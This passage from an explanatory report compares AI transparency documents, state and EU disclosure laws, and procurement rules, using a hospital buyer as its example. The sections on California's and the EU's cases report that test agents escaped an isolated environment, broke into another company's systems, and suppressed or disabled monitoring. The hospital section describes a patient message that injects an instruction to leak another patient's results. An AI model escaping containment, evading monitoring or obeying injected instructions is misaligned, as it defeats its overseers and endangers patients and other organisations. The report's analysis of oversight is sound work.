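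NIST also allows anyone to write a "profile", a stricter version of the template for a particular use. NIST's default profile recommends evaluation and makes third-party evaluation optional. A group of hospitals could write a profile that requires both, along with a list of known limitations. Developers would not have to follow it, but the hospitals could all ask for the same document instead of each sending its own questionnaire.

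The main gap in NIST's draft is that it covers only the model, which NIST defines as the architecture and weights, and leaves out the rest of the product, such as filters that check the model's answers. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the centre, an American advocacy group, had asked NIST for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems. Amironesei and Dunietz reply that such practices are still immature and that too little has been published about them to standardise. The omission matters to a hospital that uses Claude Fable, because the filters determine which of the hospital's requests go to another model.

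### Filling in the EU form from Anthropic's hub

A buyer can find the gaps in a transparency page by copying it into a standard form. The table below does this with Anthropic's hub entry for Sonnet 5.5 and the 36 labelled items in the Model Documentation Form:

| Items in the form | What the hub entry supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Link to the Usage Policy | Complete |
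| Intended uses | Everyday tasks, fixing bugs, creating documents | Complete |
| Developer's legal name; model name and versions | "Anthropic"; "Claude Sonnet 5.5", with no version number | Partial |
| Release date | Month and year only | Partial |
| Inputs; outputs | Types, with no maximum sizes | Partial |
| Training process | Two sentences, where the form recommends 400 words | Partial |
| Origin of the data; how the developer obtained and selected it | Kinds of source | Partial |
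| Data processing | General mention of cleaning and filtering | Partial |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | Customers use it over the internet | Not applicable |
| EU release date; proof of authenticity; earlier models it builds on | Nothing | Empty |
| Architecture; design; number of weights; reasons for training choices | Nothing | Empty |
| Distribution channels; licence; suitable types of product; means of integration | Nothing | Empty |
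| Types of data; amount; scope; checks for unsuitable data; checks for bias | Nothing | Empty |
| Training time; computing power for training and for use; energy; three items on how the developer measured these | Nothing | Empty |

Two items are complete, nine are partial, two don't apply and 23 are empty. Another reader might classify one or two differently, but the hub would still leave most of the form blank.

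Most of the form is confidential, so Anthropic may have records for the items left blank. A company building on Sonnet 5.5 should receive nine of the 23 missing items, including the licence, the distribution channels and a range for the number of weights. The other 14 are only for the authorities. They include the checks for bias and for unlawfully processed personal data, which a hospital would want to see.

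Fixed fields can change what a developer says. On the hub, Anthropic writes that the training data "may" include certain user data, but the form has a box for user data that Anthropic must either tick or leave blank.

A buyer who relied on the form alone would also lose information. The form has no field for the hub's results on honesty and political even-handedness, or for Anthropic's assessment that Sonnet 5.5 needs protections against chemical and biological misuse.

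### A record for each test score

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for test results. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation and interviewed practitioners to decide what should accompany a score. Their framework covers a test's design, preparation and running, later access to the data, and publication.

They also want every score to come with an exact description of what it measures. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" could refer to several tests. An evaluation card shows that the score belongs to the MATH family, comes from a collection of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, and measures accuracy on the advanced questions in one of those tests, MATH-500. A buyer can then see that the result covers only part of one test.

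Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the settings and developers none.

The cards only partly help identify which version of a model a developer tested. Sources may call the same model "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", so Reuel and colleagues match such names to a single identifier to bring scattered results together. But "gpt-4-0613" is OpenAI's name for a particular version from June 2023, so a buyer should check that a combined record has not mixed results from different versions.

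Unreported runs are harder to deal with. The framework includes logs and differences between runs, but the online cards draw on published information. Reuel and colleagues leave pilot runs and changes made during testing to other systems, such as preregistration, in which testers publish their plan before they start. If a developer ran a test five times and published only the best score, its card could look the same as one from a developer who ran it once. If scores varied randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five would on average be about 2.3 points too high, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

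Each card labels a result as the work of the developer, a third party or both, but the label does not show whether a third party needed the developer's permission to publish. NIST's optional field for third-party evaluation would be a natural place to disclose this, since it covers the conditions under which outsiders worked.

None of this is compulsory. Reuel and colleagues accept incomplete cards because they believe the length of earlier templates discouraged people from using them. The median card for a test was only 10.7% complete.

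### Objections to templates

Some experts worry that a template will be out of date almost as soon as developers adopt it. NIST agrees when it comes to testing. Its *Outline* (2025) for a separate standard on evaluation says the field is "developing too rapidly" for a specific, technical document. For example, a template that required today's jailbreak test would soon collect only scores too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another.

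But a template can ask which test the developer used, on what version and with what settings, instead of naming a test itself. Those questions will be useful for much longer. The 2019 model card had a section on intended use, and both the EU form and the NIST draft still have one. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* also recognises that signatories may need to take new technology into account when they provide information. Some fields already fit poorly, though. The answers on architecture and training data would be identical for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, although their safeguards differ.

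The complaint that templates encourage box-ticking has better evidence. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) accuses most developers of trying to "box-tick" their way past their obligations on training data. Many named the web archive Common Crawl but not the version they used, so nobody could work out which pages were in the data. None listed the websites it had crawled, although such a list is part of the template. The lab also found the summaries very hard to locate. OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

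Microsoft gave a particularly poor answer in the data document for its Phi-4 model. Asked whether it had used public data, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues gave the document 33% for transparency. They could not tell whether Microsoft meant it as the official summary, and the document left out the section on user data.

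Yet the template made these evasions easy to identify. California's law on training data asks only for a "high-level summary", and according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad descriptions. It is hard to tell what these descriptions leave out because there are no detailed fields to compare them with. In Europe, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google had at first published only brief descriptions in their model cards. Both companies have since published summaries that follow the template.

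AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* keeps a running count. It now lists 80 summaries, about twice as many as in early August, and 46 models that appear to need one but don't have it. Sonnet 5.5 is not on any of its lists. The grades suggest that good answers are possible:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
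| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

These grades are based on 242 checks, but they partly reflect how much a developer had to explain. The image company Bria trained its 3.2 model only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail, and scored 87% for transparency. The lab also counts optional fields as compulsory, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law.

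Developers also object that detailed forms would reveal trade secrets. The EU responds by giving less information to people who need it less. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, and the public summary gives the amount of data only in broad bands. This protects companies at the expense of their customers and of rightsholders, who can't tell from "licensed data" or an unnamed website whether a developer used their work.

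The last objection is that a template standardises a company's claims without checking them, so a completed form can still contain false numbers. But precise claims are easier to test. For example, researchers often estimate the computing power used to train a model with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of calculations, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The AI Office can ask for all three figures, so it can check whether they are roughly consistent.

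The form's examples show how such a check would work. One gives 73 billion weights and another 15 trillion tokens, which together imply about 6.6 × 10²⁴ calculations. The example for computing power is 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly four times as many. These examples were not meant to describe one model, but if a developer submitted those numbers, the AI Office would have good reason to ask for an explanation. The developer might have used the data several times, done a great deal of post-training, or made a mistake. Nobody could run this check on Anthropic's phrase "large, diverse datasets", because it contains no figures.

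A careful developer could still submit false figures that agree with one another. Someone else could check test scores by repeating the test, but this rarely happens. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and test in their collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half the cases. Different settings could explain many of those differences, but the published records usually lack the details needed to check.

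## How regulators use developer disclosures

A regulator can sometimes make a developer hand over the records behind its system card, which a buyer such as a hospital usually can't do. The regulator might start by checking that the developer published the card on time, then compare the card with the developer's own safety policy. If the two don't match, it can ask for the underlying evidence. If a statement turns out to be false, it may be able to seek a penalty.

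California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that support some of these steps, but regulators have had little practice using these laws. California's two laws took effect in January 2026, the EU's enforcement powers began that August, and the New York and Illinois laws start in 2027.

### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, California's main law on advanced AI. The law applies to "frontier developers", those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It places extra duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

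Outsiders can't always tell whether the act covers a model. As a rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion weights to pass the threshold. The act also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's hub gives neither the number of weights nor the number of training tokens for Sonnet 5.5. The legislature told the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review of the definitions, whether people outside the company can verify who falls under the act.

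A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, supported languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. The hub's entry for Sonnet 5.5 lists no languages, but this isn't necessarily a violation, because the act lets a developer put the required information in a larger document such as a system card. For the same reason, a developer can comply even if its transparency page is weeks out of date.

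Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far they involved third-party evaluators, and the other steps they took to follow their own safety framework. A developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently meet the requirement on third-party evaluators by saying so, and the ministry would at least learn that nobody outside the company had checked.

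The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A wrong dose in a patient summary falls far below this threshold, so a developer can satisfy the act without publishing any test of medical accuracy.

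SB 53 might have changed two disputes from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview without a model card, but the act doesn't exempt previews as such, only access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI didn't publish a card for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. SB 53 defines frontier models by a numerical threshold instead of the company's judgment, although a model below the threshold would still need no report.

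A regulator can then compare the report with the developer's framework. Every large developer must publish a framework explaining its practices, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, uses third parties and protects unreleased weights. Violating that framework is illegal. But each developer writes its own, so it can lower its risk of a violation by promising little. It can also weaken its promises later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

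Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This preserves the evidence for an investigation, but the act doesn't require developers to send that version to the state. Large developers do send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see them.

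Under the ban on false statements, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large one also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. OpenAI's faulty HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra would fall outside the ban whatever caused the error, because they concern health questions, so the hospital would have to rely on its contract or on general consumer law.

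Only the state's attorney general can sue under these provisions, for up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.01% of that revenue, and bad publicity or a court order could easily cost it more.

### Training data under AB 2013

California's AB 2013 covers far more companies, because it has no threshold for computing power or revenue. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) explains that the law applies to generative AI systems released since January 1, 2022 and offered to Californians, free or for a fee, with a few exceptions, such as systems used only for security. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, the developer must post documentation about its training data on its website, and again before each substantial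 modification becomes available.

A regulator can easily check whether a transparency page exists, but not whether it is complete. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define the "high-level" summary it requires, has no compliance mechanism and doesn't address trade secrets. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, the legislature first planned to require a description of each dataset, but changed this to a less burdensome summary. The firm argues that a single summary of all the data may still not be enough. The law lists 12 elements, including the sources or owners of the datasets, and a bare list of sources wouldn't show who supplied which data.

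xAI has attacked the same vagueness from the other side. In a court challenge described in *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, an online encyclopedia article, the company argued that the law is unconstitutional because it leaves terms such as "high-level" and "datasets" undefined. It also raised trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI considers that argument weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to comply, which suggests that a company can do so without revealing sensitive details.

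### New York, Illinois and the first compulsory audit

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says that large developers must register with the state by that date, and that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. DIGIT, a new office within the state's financial regulator, will run the system.

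According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new state centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review the companies' safety frameworks. This review could catch frameworks that commit companies to very little, which checking only that a framework exists would miss.

Illinois went further in July 2026 and made independent audits compulsory. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) explains that from 2028 a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state.

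| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

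Sources disagree about whether New York's law requires an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, describe Illinois as the only one of the three states with an audit requirement, and Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* calls Illinois's annual audit the first in the country.

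The hospital will learn from the Illinois audit whether a developer kept its promises, but not whether its model is safe. An auditor could find that the developer ran every test in its framework and reported the results accurately, even if the tests were too easy. The law does not require the auditor to rerun the tests.

Opponents also doubted that anyone was qualified to do the audits. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes an objection that nothing in an earlier draft would stop a "next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Amendments then clarified who could conduct an audit and what it should include. TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected because no national standards or certifications exist for judging compliance with AI safety rules. The bill nevertheless passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's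 *IL SB0315*. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

### Whether federal action has displaced the state laws

Federal law has not displaced state AI safety laws so far. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking them, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. An act of Congress could displace SB 53, which gives way to federal law where the two conflict. In July 2026, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* called such legislation unlikely in the near term and described the three state laws as a de facto national framework. The laws also apply to developers elsewhere whose models are available to people in those states.

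The federal government has turned to voluntary promises instead. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, along with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed an accord with Trump in September 2026 that commits them to "robust internal controls". Like the White House commitments of 2023, the accord is voluntary, and a company that broke it would face no penalty under SB 53 unless it had also broken its own framework or one of the act's other rules.

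### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has already taken a developer to court over its safety statements. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. California opened an investigation, and at the end of September Bonta served a subpoena for information. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16.

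In the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta compares OpenAI's public assurances with its alleged conduct. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The complaint alleges that the company broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has also admitted to the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

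According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas for the evidence behind the statements with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, the regulator asked for more than the public could see, but much of what it received was already public. OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and had published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The spokesperson also said the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

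The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One possible reason is that those laws allow broader remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, but SB 53 allows only civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Another is that SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in at another company would have to qualify in some other way, for example if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

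Bonta also uses OpenAI's later disclosures against it. In October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and the complaint cites this as evidence of danger. That is a reasonable use of a public document, but it could make other companies more reluctant to publish bad news voluntarily. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring such reports and lowering penalties for companies that disclose promptly.

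### What the EU can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, the public gets a summary of the training data, companies that build on a model get part of the technical documentation, and the AI Office can ask for much more. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also send the AI Office a report on the risks of their most powerful models and the safeguards around them. The strictest duties start at 10²⁵ training calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, so they cover more models. A model with about 110 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach that level.

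The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can request documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If those aren't enough, it can use an API or the source code to evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

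The act's rule on false information covers more subjects than SB 53's. The Commission can fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, whatever the subject. A false figure for the amount of training data could therefore lead to a fine, even if it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. But the rule covers answers to the Commission, not everything on a transparency page.

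The Commission's first prominent inquiries concern how developers test and contain their models. By mid-October 2026, it had questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

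The companies' disclosures therefore gave the Commission a reason to ask questions. It is less clear whether the Commission can do more. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a finished model but might have no power over the most dangerous period of its development.

### Anthropic's answers to the G7 questionnaire

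The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs, is voluntary and has no fines or inspectors. In its April 2025 report, Anthropic mentioned its transparency hub in all but three of its answers to the lettered questions. The exceptions were whether it uses incident reports to identify risks ("yes"), whether it trains staff on its policies, and how people can tell they are talking to an AI system.

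Referring to the hub saves Anthropic work and reduces the risk that two official filings will contradict each other, but it can leave specific questions unanswered. One item on security has five parts, including how often the company reviews its security measures and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Anthropic answered all five by referring to two parts of the hub. An official has to search those pages for each answer and, if one is missing, can't tell whether the answer is "no" or just wasn't written down.

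In the report it filed, Anthropic refers readers to the hub's model report for information on training data. The model report's wording on user data has also changed several times since the filing. A link to a dated copy would have preserved the original answer and taken almost no effort.

In one of the report's few direct and easily checked statements, Anthropic wrote that it publishes a card or addendum with each model release and will "update our Transparency Hub accordingly". Three weeks after Claude Fable 5.2 was released in November 2026, the hub still had no entry for it. Anthropic hadn't promised a deadline, so this isn't clearly a broken promise. An official who wanted to hold the company to its answer would need to ask how soon after a release it will update the hub.

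### How much a regulator should verify

Defenders of California's approach call it "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may expose people to serious harm. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, the report recommends that the state let them design their own safety practices and require them to publish the evidence. Government bodies should then check what the companies say, and lawmakers can use the results to write better rules.

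The Carnegie report's contributors have close ties to both regulators and AI developers. One has since joined the California office that receives the developers' risk reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves. These ties give the group practical knowledge, but they also give readers a reason to look for less connected critics.

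*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The OpenAI case supports much of this criticism. The attorney general could issue subpoenas, but began the investigation only after a break-in at another company became public. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

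Others think requiring only disclosure is proportionate for now. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a much narrower, "very light-touch" successor. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents disclosure as a way to gather the information future policy will need. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that some critics consider even SB 53 too burdensome and say it could slow innovation.

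Without agreed standards, two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about whether a developer had "substantially complied" with a vaguely worded framework. This is a better argument against audits than cost, which is a weak objection for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois has given itself until 2028, which leaves time to write some standards but doesn't guarantee that they will be written.

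Developers also can't disclose what they don't know. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. An honest report written before then would have left out the loss of control. An outside check might have found the weakness in OpenAI's monitoring earlier, whether or not the company was honest.

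## How purchasers use developer disclosures

A buyer can refuse to sign a contract until the developer provides the evidence it wants, though it can't subpoena the developer. A careful purchase has five steps: screening vendors, investigating a shortlist, writing the contract, testing the product before accepting it, and monitoring it afterwards.

A transparency page is most useful for screening. In a few minutes, the hospital's buyer can rule out a model that doesn't accept scanned letters or a developer that publishes no safety results. When investigating the shortlist, the buyer uses the page mainly to find the system card. The vendor generally isn't bound by anything on the page unless the contract includes it. The page can't replace an acceptance test, because the developer has never seen the hospital's messages or the product built for them. It is also too slow for monitoring, because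 a new model can be missing from it for weeks.

### What US agencies must request

The US government has an official list of documents that its agencies must request, in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum also known as M-26-04. OMB, the White House Office of Management and Budget, wrote it to carry out a July 2025 executive order under which agencies should buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Whenever an agency invites bids for a language model, it must ask the vendor for four things. The hub's entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 would help with two of them:

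| What agencies must request | What the hub entry offers |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | A link to the policy |
| Model, system or data cards | A link to the system card |
| Resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides | Nothing |
| A way for users to report outputs that break the two principles | Nothing |

A vendor can meet much of OMB's minimum requirements with documents the developer has already published. OMB sets no pass mark and doesn't specify what a card must contain, so an agency might get 200 pages about one model and a much shorter document about another.

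Agencies can ask for more information if their planned use calls for it, including the instructions built into the system, the types of output its filters block, any training that took place outside the United States, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. If the vendor didn't develop the model, agencies can also ask what controls the vendor has added. Where practicable, OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

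In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum's text supports both criticisms. Even the longer list relies on the vendor's own bias results, although an agency that receives the method could repeat the test. OMB asks agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them.

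In the memorandum, OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies also had to set up a process by March 2026 for their staff to report outputs that break the principles. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

### The contract clause that followed

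The documents an agency collects before buying show what the vendor knew at the time. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, has since written a clause, effective October 19, 2026, with duties that continue after the sale. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies when a language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it.

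GSA softened the neutrality language in its AI acquisition policy after criticism from industry. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, and that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government keeps the right to run its own automated assessments of bias, truthfulness and safety, and to suspend use of the model at any time. This right is probably more useful to a buyer than the stricter wording would have been, because an agency with good tests no longer has to accept the vendor's scores, though it helps much less if the agency lacks the staff to write those tests.

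The clause also covers data more firmly than a transparency page, which the developer can reword at any time. Contractors may not use government data to train or improve models unless the contract expressly authorises it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. They must keep the data separate from other customers' data and normally delete it when the contract ends.

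Some agencies can try a model before making a larger purchase. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reported that 43 agencies had signed up for GSA's low-cost access to commercial AI tools. Laura Stanton, a GSA official, said agencies could get an enterprise licence for leading models for $1 or less, which gave them a chance to test the technology. An agency risks getting used to the product it tries and then finding it hard to switch. GSA's clause reduces this risk by requiring contractors to help export government data in open or standard formats, as Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains.

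### Australia's technical standard

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency bases its *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) on agencies' duties rather than a list of documents. The standard has 148 criteria, some required and others recommended, covering everything from designing a system to shutting it down. It applies whether an agency builds a system or buys one, and an agency that adopts the standard is accountable for meeting it. Agencies may use transparency documents to support their assessments, but using them doesn't transfer that responsibility to the developer.

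How much an agency can do alone depends on what it buys:

| Stage | Agency builds its own tool on an existing model | Agency buys a product that a vendor runs |
|---|---|---|
| Design, monitoring and shutdown | Applies | Applies |
| Data and training | Conditional | Conditional |
| Evaluation, integration and deployment | Applies | Conditional |

"Conditional" means the agency may need the vendor's agreement, or its own rigorous testing and monitoring, to meet the criteria. A ministry that built a letter-writing tool on Claude would have to do its own evaluation of the tool. If it bought a finished product, it might have to negotiate for the access needed to evaluate it.

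The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) requires agencies to test a system with a range of users in the conditions where they will work. Another 12 required criteria cover testing and monitoring after launch, including whether performance drifts. The DTA only recommends red teaming, which seems too lenient for a system that the public can message.

In separate advice on trials, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix 3* suggests that agencies define measures of success, such as accuracy, fairness and user satisfaction, and link payments to evidence of what they learned from the trial. This gives the vendor a reason to help with the trial. An agency that has already paid in full has less influence if the results are poor.

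### A hospital buys a patient-message assistant

Suppose the hospital now wants an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages, with a clinician checking each draft before it goes out. A software company offers one built on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The company has written its own instructions for the model and connected it to the hospital's patient records and appointment system. The hospital might ask eight questions:

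| Question | Where to get the answer | What other documents add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer's policy allow this use? | Transparency page, through its link to the policy | The EU's standard form also covers the policy |
| Who keeps patients' messages, for how long, and may anyone train on them? | Contract | The page describes past training data in general terms |
| How often are drafts wrong on the hospital's own messages? | Hospital's own test | The system card covers general accuracy |
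| How good are the drafts in patients' languages? | Hospital's own test | The page lists no languages |
| How does the assistant behave with the vendor's instructions and tools? | Hospital's own test | The contract can require the vendor to disclose both |
| Can a message trick the assistant into misusing its tools? | System card for the model, own test for the product | The contract can limit what the tools may do |
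| Does it recognise a message from a patient in danger? | Hospital's own test, with clinicians | The system card may report known weaknesses |
| Which model version is inside, and will the vendor give notice before changing it? | Contract | The standard form identifies the model's versions |

The hospital needs to know how easily the model can be tricked, because anyone who can write to the hospital can put text in front of it. A message might ask for an appointment and also tell the model to attach another patient's test results. Anthropic's published attack success rates can help the hospital compare models, but the damage an attack can do depends on whether the vendor lets the assistant open other patients' records.

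To measure accuracy, the hospital could take 400 old messages, have the assistant draft replies and ask clinicians to mark the serious errors. If they found eight, the error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9% to 3.9%. At 1,000 messages a day, clinicians checking the drafts would have to catch between about 9 and 39 serious errors.

Those 400 messages would show little about smaller groups of patients. If 40 were in Polish and the assistant made no serious errors in them, its true rate of serious errors in Polish could still be as high as 7%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take about 300 drafts without a serious error, so a hospital with four main languages would need about 1,200. At three minutes per draft, reviewing them would take 60 hours of clinicians' time, which is substantial. But the hospital can't get these error rates from the developer's transparency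 page, because the developer wrote it before the product existed.

The test should also cover the people who check the drafts, because a busy clinician may approve a fluent reply that contains the wrong dose. The hospital could plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the clinicians catch. If they catch 90% of the errors, a 2% error rate in drafts becomes 0.2% in the replies patients receive. At 1,000 messages a day, that is two serious errors a day.

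Real messages make the best test, but they contain medical information. The hospital therefore needs a written agreement on storing the messages and training AI on them before the trial starts, even if it hasn't decided whether to buy.

### The model and the product around it

The transparency page describes Sonnet 5.5, but the hospital is buying a larger system that includes the model. The system's behaviour also depends on the vendor's instructions, the records it retrieves, the tools it can use and any filters on its answers.

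The instructions alone can matter a great deal, as Anthropic's different even-handedness scores for the API and claude.ai showed. The hospital's vendor wrote its own prompt, so neither set of scores describes the vendor's product.

The other parts of a product, such as the software that searches for patient records, can add errors that no test of the model would detect. Suppose a hospital's assistant uses a model that drafts a correct reply 99% of the time when it has the right patient record, and the vendor's search finds the right record 95% of the time. If the wrong record always leads to a wrong reply, only about 94% of the hospital's drafts will be correct (0.99 × 0.95), even though the vendor could truthfully advertise a model that is 99% accurate.

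A product can also be safer than its model. If the vendor sends every message that mentions self-harm straight to a nurse, a related weakness reported in the system card matters less. The hospital needs to know which protections the vendor has added and whether they work.

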